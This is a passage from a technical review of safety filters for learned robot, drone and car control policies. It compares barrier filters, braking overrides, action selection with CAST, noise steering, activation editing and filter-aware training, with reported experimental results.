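Römer and colleagues counted a violation whenever the robot was moving too fast to rule out a harmful contact, given everything the person could have done next, so a violation did not always mean that the robot hit someone. The unfiltered policies were in violation 56% of the time. The demonstrations had taught them the tasks but not how to keep a safe distance from a moving person.

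In plots of randomly chosen sorting trials, the barrier filter pushed the gripper outside the region that the demonstrations covered. The policy often failed from there, and when it recovered, it usually took a few seconds. This is consistent with unfamiliar states causing the failures. But moving the gripper away from its work would also make a policy slower and less accurate, even if it handled new positions well. Starting the same policy from those displaced positions without the filter would separate the two effects.

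A filter that changes a robot's movements can prevent failures as well as cause them, and its net effect on success depends on how many of each. *VLPSA* (2026) reports tests of a whole-body safety filter used with vision-language-action models that had no extra training. The filter improved collision avoidance in every case. It also raised the success rate on some tasks, by preventing collisions that would have ended the attempt, but interfered with the robot's work on others.

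### The same idea in a car

Ku and Lyu applied path-consistent correction to a diffusion-based driving planner. Their filter keeps the steering that the planned path requires and adjusts only the speed. If driving on would bring the car closer to another vehicle, the filter caps the speed according to the remaining margin. A speed of zero is always within the cap, so there is always a permitted speed. However, the proof covers only the car's own motion, not the movement of other vehicles or the time a car needs to stop.

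The filter works inside the planner's denoising process. At each step, the planner estimates the finished route, the filter lowers the planned speed where necessary, and the system adds noise to the result before the planner continues. Because each correction comes before the route is final, the planner can adapt the rest of the route to it.

Ku and Lyu tested their method and other safety methods on all 68 scenes in a standard set of simulated traffic scenes where the original planner crashed. The car crashed in 74% to 89% of them with the other methods and in 10.29% with theirs. They attribute many of the remaining crashes to simulated traffic that closed in on the car from all sides.

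They also scored the car from 0 to 1 on a combination of collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to speed limits. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on the full standard set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a set of harder scenes, so the car did not become safer just by staying still.

When Ku and Lyu corrected only the finished plan, the crash rate on the 68 scenes was 16.91%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the kind of correction, and less from letting the planner adapt. This simpler version took 1.5 times as long as the original planner, while the full method took five times as long and produced only two plans a second.

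### Braking is also an override

PACS replaces the policy's command whenever a check fails, so it is an action override, and its guarantee does not depend on the policy. The policy still sets the arm's path, but the safety layer controls how fast the arm follows it. The barrier filter's poor results are evidence only against overrides that push the arm off its path.

The results support part of Zongo and Wei's argument, because a safety layer that preserved the learned movement did far better than one that replaced it. But they also show that a designer can preserve learned behaviour without giving the policy final control over the action.

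An override can keep a system on its path and still fail. The drones' override kept them on their routes but did not reduce conflicts. Their policy controlled only speed, so changing the speed replaced the policy's entire decision. By contrast, most of a robot arm policy's skill is in the path it chooses, and braking preserves that path.

Braking can also be unsafe in some settings. A stationary arm rarely hurts anyone, but Ku and Lyu point out that an emergency stop can be hazardous in dense traffic, and many aircraft cannot stop in flight. Static obstacles are another difficulty. If someone leaves a box in the arm's path, PACS will stop the arm in front of it, and the arm can continue only if the policy proposes a different path. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave static ones to future work.

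### When the filter cancels the policy's command

Barrier filters can also make a machine stop permanently. Suppose a robot's goal is at (0, 0), and a round pillar with a radius of 1 m is centred at (3, 0). The robot's policy ignores the pillar and heads straight for the goal at 1 m/s per metre of remaining distance. The robot approaches from the side of the pillar opposite the goal and reaches the pillar's edge at (4, 0).

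The policy now commands 4 m/s towards the goal, straight into the pillar. The filter replaces this with the nearest command that does not take the robot closer to the pillar's centre, which is zero. The robot stops, so the next observation is the same as the last, and the policy and filter compute the same commands again.

Control engineers call such a point an *undesired equilibrium*. For a robot that moves at whatever velocity it receives as a command, it occurs at a state x where

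h(x) = 0 and π(x) = −λ∇h(x), with λ > 0

Here ∇h(x) is the direction in which the safety margin grows fastest, so the policy's action points directly at the boundary. The filter adds λ∇h(x) to that action, and the sum is zero.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this condition in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. These equilibria occur only at the edge of the safe set, where every valid barrier function pushes at right angles to the boundary. Their positions therefore do not depend on which barrier function the designer uses to describe that set or on γ, which sets how fast the margin may shrink, so changing γ will not remove the problem.

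Whether a robot gets stuck depends on how it moves when it is slightly off the centre line. If it reaches the pillar 1° off the line, the filter cancels only the part of the command that points into the pillar, leaving about 0.05 m/s of sideways motion (3 × sin 1°). This motion grows as the robot moves round the pillar, so it soon gets past. Mathematicians call this kind of equilibrium a *saddle point*. Few starting positions lead exactly to a saddle point, but a robot that passes close to one can lose a lot of time.

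A stable equilibrium is worse. If the obstacle is a U-shaped wall with its open side facing the robot, the robot drives in and stops at the back. A small push to the side doesn't help, because heading for the goal brings it back to the same place.

For a single obstacle of limited size on a flat surface, Mestres and colleagues show that the number of undesired equilibria is always odd, so there is at least one. If there are k, then (k + 1)/2 are saddle points and (k − 1)/2 are stable points that can trap the robot. With three equilibria, for example, two are saddle points and one is a trap. Mestres and colleagues also give an example of an obstacle that creates a stable trap for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

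These proofs assume a smooth controller that would reach its goal from anywhere without the filter, and a trained policy may not meet that assumption. A policy that has learned to go round pillars will seldom activate the filter, and the randomness in a diffusion policy might move a robot away from a saddle point. But neither learned avoidance nor randomness is likely to free a robot from a deep U-shaped trap unless the policy can plan a way out.

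In some systems, the filter can prevent the robot from settling anywhere. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional example in which the filtered system circles an obstacle forever. Choi and colleagues show that a filter can keep its own safety condition satisfied while other parts of the state grow without limit. This could happen to a two-wheeled balancing robot, which must roll its wheels forward a little before it can lean back and stop. A filter that constrains only the distance between the wheels and a wall may block that small movement, causing the robot to topple over even though its wheels stay clear of the wall.

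### Robots that block each other

*Deadlock* is a state in which several robots remain safe but stop making progress. When two robots meet head-on in a corridor, each robot's filter can cancel the command to go forward. If both robots follow the same rule and neither has priority, neither moves. The risk of deadlock is greatest when each robot chooses its own actions, because no central controller can make one give way.

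The common remedy of adding small random movements does not guarantee that a deadlock will end or stay resolved. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, developed a more systematic method. Each robot calculates a risk R, which rises as its neighbours get closer and approach faster, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

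ζ = 1 / (1 + e^(−t(R − c)))

The designer chooses c, the level of risk at which the remedy takes effect, and t, how abruptly it does so. When ζ is near 0, the robot heads for its goal as usual. As ζ approaches 1, the controller calculates the route as if the robot's position had been rotated, which temporarily changes its steering direction. A deadlock at the boundary requires the pull of the goal and the push of the filter to line up, so an extra barrier condition prevents this.

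This remedy resembles observation correction because it changes the position the controller works from. Earlier versions applied the rotation all the time and could disturb robots that were not at risk of deadlock.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) instead uses a central controller to set the acceleration of every robot approaching a crossing of narrow corridors. For each pair of robots, the designer enters two numbers, and the difference between them makes one robot more likely to give way without fixing the order. In one simulation, the robot due to go first broke down 10 m before the crossing, and the other went ahead of it.

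They prove that, under certain conditions, any number of robots will avoid both collisions and deadlock. The deadlock proof requires every robot's own controller to command forward motion whenever the robot is stationary, and one robot to have preference over all the others. If every robot is at a standstill, the calculation then always gives the preferred robot a positive acceleration, so the standstill cannot last.

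The proof rules out a complete standstill but does not guarantee that every robot will arrive. If one robot breaks down inside the crossing, the other stops safely at the edge and has to wait. Rostomyan and colleagues tested the method in simulations with two robots on fixed, straight routes, so its performance in a crowded warehouse is still unknown.

Safety and progress can also conflict in open spaces. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, simulated up to 30 robots with different steering and braking abilities, each crossing a small area to its own goal. Their filter blends the desired command with a stopping manoeuvre suited to the robot:

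executed command = stop + λ(desired − stop)

The method uses the largest λ from 0 to 1 that would still let the robots stop safely after the next step. Robots in an interacting group share the same λ. When Kim and colleagues let each robot choose its own λ, choices that were safe individually were unsafe together in 26 of 50 trials with 30 robots.

Kim and colleagues prove that this filter always has a permitted command and keeps the robots apart, provided each pair can stop safely when the two robots first come within range of each other. They do not prove that the robots reach their goals. In trials with 30 robots, none violated the required separation, and 85.6% arrived within the time limit. An ordinary barrier controller got 90.2% of the robots to their goals, but robots violated the separation in 86% of trials, and only 79.5% arrived without being involved in a violation.

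Another method treated every neighbour as an obstacle that might move in the worst possible way. In a crowd, this extreme caution let only 6.7% of the robots arrive, and it did not prevent violations, which occurred in every trial.

The robots in these multi-robot studies followed hand-written controllers. A trained policy may have learned to give way, which would make deadlocks rarer. But a filter that treats both robots alike could cancel the movement one of them makes to give way.

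## Choosing among actions the policy itself proposes

If a safety layer can only brake, a robot arm blocked by a box stays stopped until the policy proposes a way around it. A diffusion policy can propose many action chunks for the same observation, so the layer can instead sample several and execute a safe one.

*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) presents a method of this kind called CAST, for constraints that appear only after training, such as a new shelf above the work area. For each decision, CAST draws several chunks from the unchanged policy, usually eight. It predicts the motion each chunk would cause and discards any that would break the constraint, allowing a margin for prediction error. A statistical method called conformal calibration can set this margin. The chunks that pass are called *certified*.

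A *critic* then estimates how likely each certified chunk is to lead to success, and the robot executes the chunk with the highest estimate. The critic is five small networks trained on the policy's earlier attempts, before the constraint is known. If no chunk passes, CAST falls back on an ordinary filter, which edits one of the chunks. The critic only ranks certified chunks, so its errors can make the task fail but can't make a certified chunk unsafe.

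CAST divides decision authority. The policy determines which movements are available, and the safety layer picks one.

### How far selection can stray from the policy

Let β be the probability that a single chunk from the policy passes the check. The probability that at least one of N chunks passes, which Moroncelli and Roveda call the availability, is

p = 1 − (1 − β)^N

They measure how far the executed actions are from the policy's usual ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Reddy and colleagues used to compare beliefs. Whenever a certified chunk exists, they prove that

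log(1/β) ≤ distance ≤ log(N/p) ≤ log(1/β) + log N

The lower limit applies to any method that executes only certified chunks, and executing the first certified chunk achieves it exactly. Choosing among N chunks adds at most log N, no matter how the critic ranks them.

The upper limit holds because the robot can make a given kind of movement only if at least one of the N chunks contains it, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single chunk. Dividing by p restricts the calculation to batches with a certified chunk, so selection makes that kind of movement at most N/p times as likely as it is under the policy alone.

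Suppose one chunk in five passes, so β = 0.2, and N = 8. The availability p is then 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.83, and N/p is 9.6. The distance is between 1.61 and 2.26 nats (natural-log units), while the simpler limit, log(1/β) + log N, gives 3.69. If the policy makes a movement once in 1,000 draws, CAST makes it in at most about 1 in 100 of these decisions.

A filter that projects actions onto the edge of the safe set has no such limit. Suppose a policy proposes speeds spread between 6 and 12 m/s, and the filter caps them at 8. Every faster proposal becomes exactly 8 m/s. The policy has zero probability of producing that exact value, so the distance is infinite.

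The distance would also be infinite if the filter only changed 8.01 m/s to 8 m/s, which would hardly matter to a car. The theorem therefore doesn't show that projection is harmful, and Moroncelli and Roveda accept that the effect of a projection depends on where the edited action leads. The theorem also covers only one decision, and small departures from the policy can add up over a task with dozens of decisions.

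In the example, 17% of batches contain no certified chunk, and CAST then uses a fallback that the theorem doesn't cover. In simulated trials in which a robot arm fitted a square nut over a peg, every attempt that broke the constraint had used an uncertified fallback. None of the 554 attempts that used only certified chunks broke it.

### Five constraints on one task

The main comparison used a simulated arm that picks up a can and puts it in a target location. The table gives the share of 200 attempts that completed the task without breaking the constraint. The last column gives each method's highest violation rate.

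| Method | Moving obstacle | Fast obstacle | Pillar | Ceiling and wall | Effort limit | Violations, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 73.5% |
| Output filter | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 2.5% |
| Projection during denoising | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 1.0% |
| DPCC | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.5% |
| Noise optimisation | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 1.5% |
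| Selection without a critic | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 1.5% |
| Select, then filter | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.5% |
| CAST | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.5% |
| CAST with guard | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.5% |

DPCC projects several chunks during denoising and executes the one that needed the least correction. "Select, then filter" takes the chunk the critic scores highest, whether or not it is safe, then edits it if necessary. If the policy's first proposal is certified, the guard keeps it unless all five networks score another one higher.

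Without a critic, selection executes the first certified chunk that the policy proposes. It averaged 0.50 over the five constraints, about the same as the 0.49 for the output filter, which overrides the policy's actions. This counts against the idea that a policy does better simply because the safety layer leaves its decisions intact.

The gain came from the critic's scores, since it disappeared when Moroncelli and Roveda shuffled them. The critic also helped when an override acted last. On the four constraints other than the effort limit, "select, then filter" averaged 0.82 and CAST averaged 0.85.

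The order mattered much more under the effort limit, where the filter had to scale down the whole movement instead of adding a small detour. With the limit set at 0.15 instead of the table's 0.25, CAST succeeded in 53% of attempts, scaling the policy's own chunk in 26%, and "select, then filter" in 16%. (The table exaggerates the plain filter's weakness here, because that filter limited the effort of every chunk and CAST only had to limit the average. Under the same rule as CAST, the filter reached 0.46.)

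With no constraint, the policy completed the task in only 56% of attempts. Choosing the chunk the critic scored highest out of eight raised this to 91%, so much of CAST's advantage comes from making a mediocre policy better at its task. The output filter's results with obstacles, 47% to 61%, are close to the policy's unconstrained 56%, so overriding barely reduced success on this task. Römer and colleagues' barrier filter, by contrast, reduced success on their can task to zero.

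### When ranking backfires

Moroncelli and Roveda derive an exact formula for what the critic adds. Each decision contributes

availability × (the most that ranking could gain − what the critic's errors lose)

Ranking cannot help if no chunk passes or if all the certified chunks are equally good. A policy that worked from camera images had the second problem, since the best of its eight chunks was worth only 0.013 more than their average, compared with 0.051 for the policy in the table. CAST raised the camera-based policy's success rate with the moving obstacle from 0.62 to 0.73, a much smaller gain than it gave the other policy.

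Drawing more chunks raises the availability but also the chance that the critic greatly overrates one of them. Suppose the critic does this for one chunk in 100. A batch of eight contains such a chunk 8% of the time and a batch of 32 contains one 28% of the time, and the overrated chunk is likely to get the highest score. On the can task, success was 0.87 with either two or eight chunks and 0.77 with 32.

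Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, found a similar effect on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. They measured safety directly, counting any spill or collision as a violation. Their method generates 50 actions and ranks them by a learned safety score ψ, which comes from the approximation

chance of staying safe for t steps ≈ c × ψ(s, a) × γ^t

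The constants c and γ are the same for every action, so a higher ψ means a safer action. The network learned ψ from 150 successful demonstrations and 203 that ended in a spill or collision. Actions with higher scores were generally safer, but the highest-scoring action did worse than the tenth highest. Jang and colleagues think the top-scoring actions were often unlike the training data, which made their scores unreliable. They ran only 20 trials per setting, so the exact ranks mean little. Unlike CAST, the method has no separate safety check, so an error in the score can cause an accident.

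### Whether safe proposals will remain available

A certified chunk can still lead to a dead end. Suppose a policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and a new keep-out zone blocks the right-hand route further on. The first chunk of either route passes the check. A critic trained before the zone was added may score the right-hand route slightly higher, and CAST will then choose that route unless all eight proposed chunks go left, a 1 in 256 chance. Executing the first certified chunk instead would work half the time.

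Moroncelli and Roveda address this with *viability*, the probability that, after executing a chunk, the policy will keep proposing at least one certified chunk at each of the next L decisions, or reach the goal first. Their extended method, CAST-V, estimates viability by simulating four continuations of each candidate. It executes the chunk with the highest critic score among those with a viability of at least 0.5, or the most viable chunk if none reaches 0.5.

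They tested this on a simulated unicycle robot, which moves forward and turns. With no zone present, its policies completed the task in 98% of attempts, so they were much more competent than the can policy. When unfamiliar zones blocked one of two routes, CAST succeeded in 81% of attempts, CAST-V in 99%, and the output filter in 72%. The robot stalled in 15% of attempts with CAST and 0.4% with CAST-V.

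The lookahead had to be long enough to cover the choice of route. The success rate was 80% to 83% with a lookahead of one, two or four decisions, and 99% with a lookahead of eight. Drawing more chunks without looking ahead lowered the success rate, and with 1,024 chunks CAST succeeded in 14% of attempts.

The viability check also reached 99% without the critic. This qualifies the result from the can task. Preserving a policy's own actions can be enough if the policy is competent and the layer checks what the policy will be able to do next. With neither the critic nor that check, selection reached 74%, again about the same as the output filter.

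A predictive filter that planned 20 steps (2 seconds) ahead succeeded in 75% of attempts. It searched for movements the robot could physically make, whether or not the policy would propose them. CAST-V looked 3.2 seconds ahead, so the filter's shorter horizon may explain part of the difference between their results.

After the critic was trained on randomly placed zones, CAST and the override, "select, then filter", both rose to 98%. If the selected chunk already takes the open route, the filter has little to change.

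Estimating viability takes a lot of computation. CAST-V can need over 1,000 policy samples per decision on the unicycle, compared with eight for CAST. A version that learns viability from recorded attempts adds almost no computing time and reached 95%. On a simulated quadcopter facing a no-fly zone, this version reached 98%, compared with 68% for CAST and 44% for the output filter. The output filter kept the aircraft out of the zone but crashed it in 56% of flights.

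Keeping options available can also slow a robot that was already doing well. On the can task with a shifted pillar, the success rate fell from 88% with CAST to 77% with CAST-V.

Neither method can find an action that the policy never proposes. Under the quadcopter's tightest energy limit, almost no chunk passed the check, and CAST succeeded in none of the flights. Scaling down the thrust succeeded in 17% of them. This limit required actions outside the policy's range, which an override can produce. CAST was tested only in simulation.

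### Steering the starting noise

CAST draws noise at random and rejects unsafe results. A safety layer can also search for noise that leads to a safe action. The policy's action is a = G(o, x), where o is the observation, G is the network and x is the starting noise. The layer changes only x and keeps o and G fixed.

Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, search for the x that minimises

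penalty for breaking constraints + λ(‖x‖²/n − 1)²

where n is the number of values in x. Random noise with many values nearly always has ‖x‖² close to n, so the second term discourages noise of a size that the policy rarely met in training. The search adjusts up to 32 noise samples in parallel. From those that lead to a safe action, it picks the one that changed least. It takes a few hundredths of a second on small policies, because they turn noise into an action in one step instead of many.

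Chen and colleagues measured safety as well as task success. The table gives results for 50 simulated trials per method and shows in brackets the share of trials with a constraint violation. Any constraint violation made the trial a failure. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block around obstacles, moving a can upright past a moving obstacle, and ten tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, a robot-arm benchmark.

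| Method | T-block score | Can success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 15 (76%) | 6% (94%) | 8% (92%) |
| Best of 32 random proposals | 29 (54%) | 12% (86%) | 6% (94%) |
| Editing the action | 47 (28%) | 90% (8%) | 60% (14%) |
| Steering the noise | 69 (0%) | 90% (0%) | 82% (2%) |

Random proposals helped little. If only one action chunk in 100 avoids the obstacle, a batch of 32 has a 28% chance of containing one that does. When no chunk in the batch was safe, this method still executed the least bad one.

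Steering the noise had its clearest advantage over editing the action on the block-pushing task, which depends on keeping the right contact. On the can task, the two had the same success rate. Moroncelli and Roveda's version of noise optimisation also did no better than the output filter on their can task, but they used a slower policy with many denoising steps, so their test was not an exact repeat.

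In the LIBERO tests, the policy alone succeeded in 8% of trials whether or not its camera image included the obstacle. Including the obstacle didn't help because the policy had never been trained to go around it. Correcting an observation would fail for the same reason.

When a real robot arm had to lift a block past an obstacle, noise steering succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. Choosing the best of 32 random proposals succeeded in 4, and the policy alone succeeded in 2. Noise steering still led to two collisions. Chen and colleagues point out that an arm may not follow a safe plan exactly, and that the robot needs a separate fail-safe for cases where no choice of noise leads to a safe action.

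Other noise-steering studies measure only task success. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced DSRL, which treats the frozen policy as part of the robot's environment. A smaller network learns by trial and error which noise to supply to the policy.

LoRN, the method by Liu and colleagues, extends this to larger models. It raised success by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for DSRL on the same tasks. One of the models starts from over 500,000 noise values, which LoRN controls through 32 numbers. On a real two-armed robot, a policy that had failed all ten attempts to put a cube in a bowl succeeded in six of ten with LoRN. The policy could already produce the necessary movements but rarely did so with random noise. A rare but safe movement could be just as hard to find by random sampling.

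### Editing the policy's internal activations

A safety layer can also change a policy's *activations*, the numbers that one part of the network passes to the next. The rest of the network then computes the action as usual. The resulting action may be one the policy would never have produced by itself, so CAST's distance limit does not apply.

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded activations during successful and failed attempts and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. They then shifted the activations along the direction the classifier had learned. On 15 simulated tasks with altered scenes, this raised π0.5's success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%. Choosing among 16 proposals with a learned score reached 58.6% and took about eight times as long per decision. On two real tasks, activation editing raised success from 18% to 38%.

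Lei and colleagues measured task success, not accidents. A direction that helped with one kind of failure could make another worse. Using the direction from one soup-can task on a version with a different background reduced success to 46%, from the unedited policy's average of 59%.

*Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to teams of robots to prevent collisions. Its policy flies eight small quadcopters through a room full of obstacles while a classifier monitors each aircraft's activations for signs of a coming collision. When the classifier finds them, a second network predicts what the activations would be ten time steps closer to the crash. This prediction replaces the current activations, so the policy responds as if the danger were nearer.

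This is close to pessimistic observation correction, except that the exaggeration happens inside the network. Das and colleagues tested it on 2,600 simulated layouts in which the unedited policy had crashed. Total collisions fell from 5,623 to 583, and 2,175 layouts had none. Testing only on layouts with crashes favours any change to the policy, since some crashes would disappear by luck. But the improvement persisted over ten more runs of each layout with random variation.

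The share of aircraft that reached their goals without a collision rose only from 58% to 64%. At most 6% of the aircraft collided, even if each of the 583 collisions involved two aircraft, so about 30% must have neither collided nor reached their goals.

The edits also had to be precise. Das and colleagues changed only the activations that represent neighbours and obstacles. When they also changed those that represent the aircraft's own motion, collisions rose to 67,951. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of ten resulted in 60,547 collisions. Exaggerating danger moderately made this policy much safer, but exaggerating it too much caused far more collisions than using no safety layer.

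Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, applied a more flexible version to the same kind of policy. A small network learns to rescale and shift selected features of the activations at every step. They aimed to produce new behaviour (following a set speed, flying in formation and avoiding surveillance cameras) and used collisions to check for side effects.

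Across 1,000 simulated layouts per task, the average formation error fell from 0.280 to 0.086. The share of collision-free runs also fell on all three tasks, from 99.0% to 98.7%, from 99.5% to 98.5% and from 99.1% to 96.5%. When the network could only shift the features and not rescale them, the share fell to between 45.8% and 80.6%.

The study also tested a network that learned to add corrections to the motor commands, using the same policy, reward and amount of training. On the speed task, this network reduced the average error from 0.322 to 0.269 m/s, while activation editing reduced it to 0.085. Only 87.7% of the network's runs were free of collisions, and almost none of the aircraft reached their goals. These results support working through the policy instead of on its output, although neither network was a safety filter. Das and colleagues also flew the formation task with four real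 quadcopters, but offer no formal guarantee that the edited system is safe.

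## Training the policy with the override in place

In every test described so far where an override disrupted a trained policy, the policy had been trained without the override. Defenders of overriding can argue that this mismatch causes the harm. If a policy trains with the override active, interventions become part of its environment, and it can learn to plan around them.

In the earlier example, a crude filter stopped the car in the path of a lorry because the lorry would be less than 45 m away a second later. Crossing takes four seconds and the lorry covers 10 m per second, so the filter lets the car finish only if the lorry is at least 85 m away at the start. A policy trained with the filter would learn from failed crossings to wait for that gap. The car would wait longer than necessary, but the filter would no longer stop it halfway.

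### The filtered decision process

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, turn this reply into a theorem. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn more reward. Researchers usually describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Oh and colleagues define a filtered version, in which every action passes through a filter F before it takes effect:

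reward = r(s, F(s, a))

next state = whatever follows from taking F(s, a) in state s

For the learning algorithm, this is an ordinary decision process whose physics happens to turn some commands into others.

The theorem assumes that F is the least-restrictive filter described earlier and that training starts inside the largest safe set. Under these assumptions, the machine never leaves that set during training, whatever actions the algorithm selects. Any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one. If the trained policy's long-run reward is within ε of the highest possible in the filtered process, it is also within ε of the reward of the best policy that never risks a failure, as long as the filter keeps running.

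The proof compares two equations. Let V(s) be the highest long-run reward available from state s. For a policy that may only choose safe actions,

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + d × average V(next state) }

where d is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the filtered process, the policy may propose any action, but the machine executes F(s, a). A perfect filter never returns an unsafe action and returns every safe action unchanged, so the machine can still execute every safe action and nothing else. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set. An equation of this form has only one solution, so the highest rewards are equal.

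Suppose slowing down is worth 5 points and holding speed is worth 8. Speeding up is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with holding speed. With the filter in place, proposing to slow down, hold speed or speed up is worth 5, 8 and 8 points respectively. The best result is 8 whether or not the policy can propose speeding up.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulations. A small car had to reach a goal in a walled square with four pillars, or drive quickly around a circle without crossing a wall. The car's observations contained 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, too many to calculate the safe set exactly, so they trained networks to estimate that set and to act as a fallback. One filter relied on the estimate alone. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action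 only if the car came almost to a stop without an accident.

The filter with the simulated check allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, but fewer than two training methods that used no filter. Both filtered policies ended with rewards at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the policy with the simulated check also learned much faster and scored clearly higher than the rest, possibly because it wasted less training on crashes.

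No comparison policy had the filter added only after training, so the results show that training with the filter need not reduce performance, but they don't show that it works better than adding the filter later.

### When the filter is only approximate

The proof requires the filter to permit exactly the safe actions. The machine can fail if the filter also permits unsafe actions, and training may never find the best safe policy if the filter forbids some safe ones. A hard push can also leave a robot with no safe action, in which case an ordinary filter has nothing to return.

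Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, designed a learned filter that still gives an answer in that case. One network estimates Q(s, a), the worst harm that would follow action a if the robot then acted as safely as possible. A positive value means a violation. A second network is the filter. It takes the policy's proposal a and learns to return the action a′ that minimises

‖a′ − a‖² + λ max(Q(s, a′) + δ, 0)

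where δ is a small safety margin and λ is a large number. If safe actions exist, the filter learns to return one close to the proposal. If none exists, the second term dominates, and the filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. The task policy trains with this filter in place and receives only the ordinary task reward.

On a circle task of the same kind, the full method scored 19.2 with no violations. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without the filter but tested it with the filter, the score fell to 9.0, and 1.6% of trials had a violation. This supports the reply more directly than Oh and colleagues' experiments do, because the same design did much worse with a policy that had not adapted to it.

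The filter only penalises danger, so it can fail almost completely if the penalty, set by λ, is too small. In a simple simulation of an object moving along a line, the highest rewards lay outside the safe zone. Halving the maximum λ barely affected safety, but cutting it to a quarter reduced the share of safe trials from 100% to 0.01%.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. Without a filter, it stayed out in 80.4% of 4,096 trials. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95% and kept 97% of its reward.

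On this task, a simpler method that corrected the commands to an already trained policy did nearly as well as training the policy with its filter. It used a barrier function to adjust the speed and direction commanded of the unfiltered walking policy, and at its best setting it was safe in 99.71% of trials with almost the same reward. Because this method changes the policy's command and leaves the joint movements to the policy, it is closer to input correction than to an override.

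When the simulation also pushed the robot, FAITH was safe in 85.5% of trials and the most cautious barrier setting in 84.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. FAITH often sacrificed the robot's balance to make it fall away from the protected area, which did not count as unsafe but lowered the reward from about 116 to 80. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that learning errors and the finite λ leave the controller without a formal guarantee. Their tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations and produced no safety statistics.

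### Robots that play against each other

Oh and colleagues' theorem covers a single machine in an environment with fixed rules. In a contest, the result also depends on an opponent, who could exploit a predictable override. For example, the opponent could keep approaching a robot to trigger its filter and make it brake.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games. It measures a policy's *exploitability*, the gap between the result the policy should get with best play and the result it gets against its most damaging opponent. A pair of policies with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

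Wu and colleagues prove that if both players train with perfect filters and reach such an equilibrium, their filtered policies are also in equilibrium in the original game, provided both players use only safe actions. If a player could do better with a different safe policy, it could have proposed that policy's actions during filtered training. The filter would have passed them unchanged, so the filtered game would not have been in equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover an opponent that breaks the safety rules.

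Wu and colleagues tested their method, S2C, in a touchdown game between two simulated four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 m. Each robot tried to reach the far end first. It lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision, with fault assigned to the robot that was approaching faster. In S2C, Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies with the filter active and kept it active in the matches.

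The experiments compared S2C with four other ways of training a safe policy, and also tested those four policies with S2C's filter added after training. In a second version of the game, one robot attacked and the other defended. Each row of the table covers 31,200 games in a round-robin tournament.

| Training method | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
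|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Same, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| Same, filter added later | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
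| Penalty that adapts to violations | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Same, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the game with equal roles, adding the filter after training made every policy safer and changed its win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and hindered their play. With separate roles, the win rates of three of the four policies fell further, by about 10 to 22 points. The policy trained by ending episodes at violations had the largest drop and became no safer.

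This comparison is the clearest evidence for the reply, because the policies used the same filter, network design and training schedule. The robot trained with the filter from the start won more games than any rival and was about as safe as the safest of them. It still broke a safety rule in about one game in ten, so the learned filter was far from the perfect one in the theorem.

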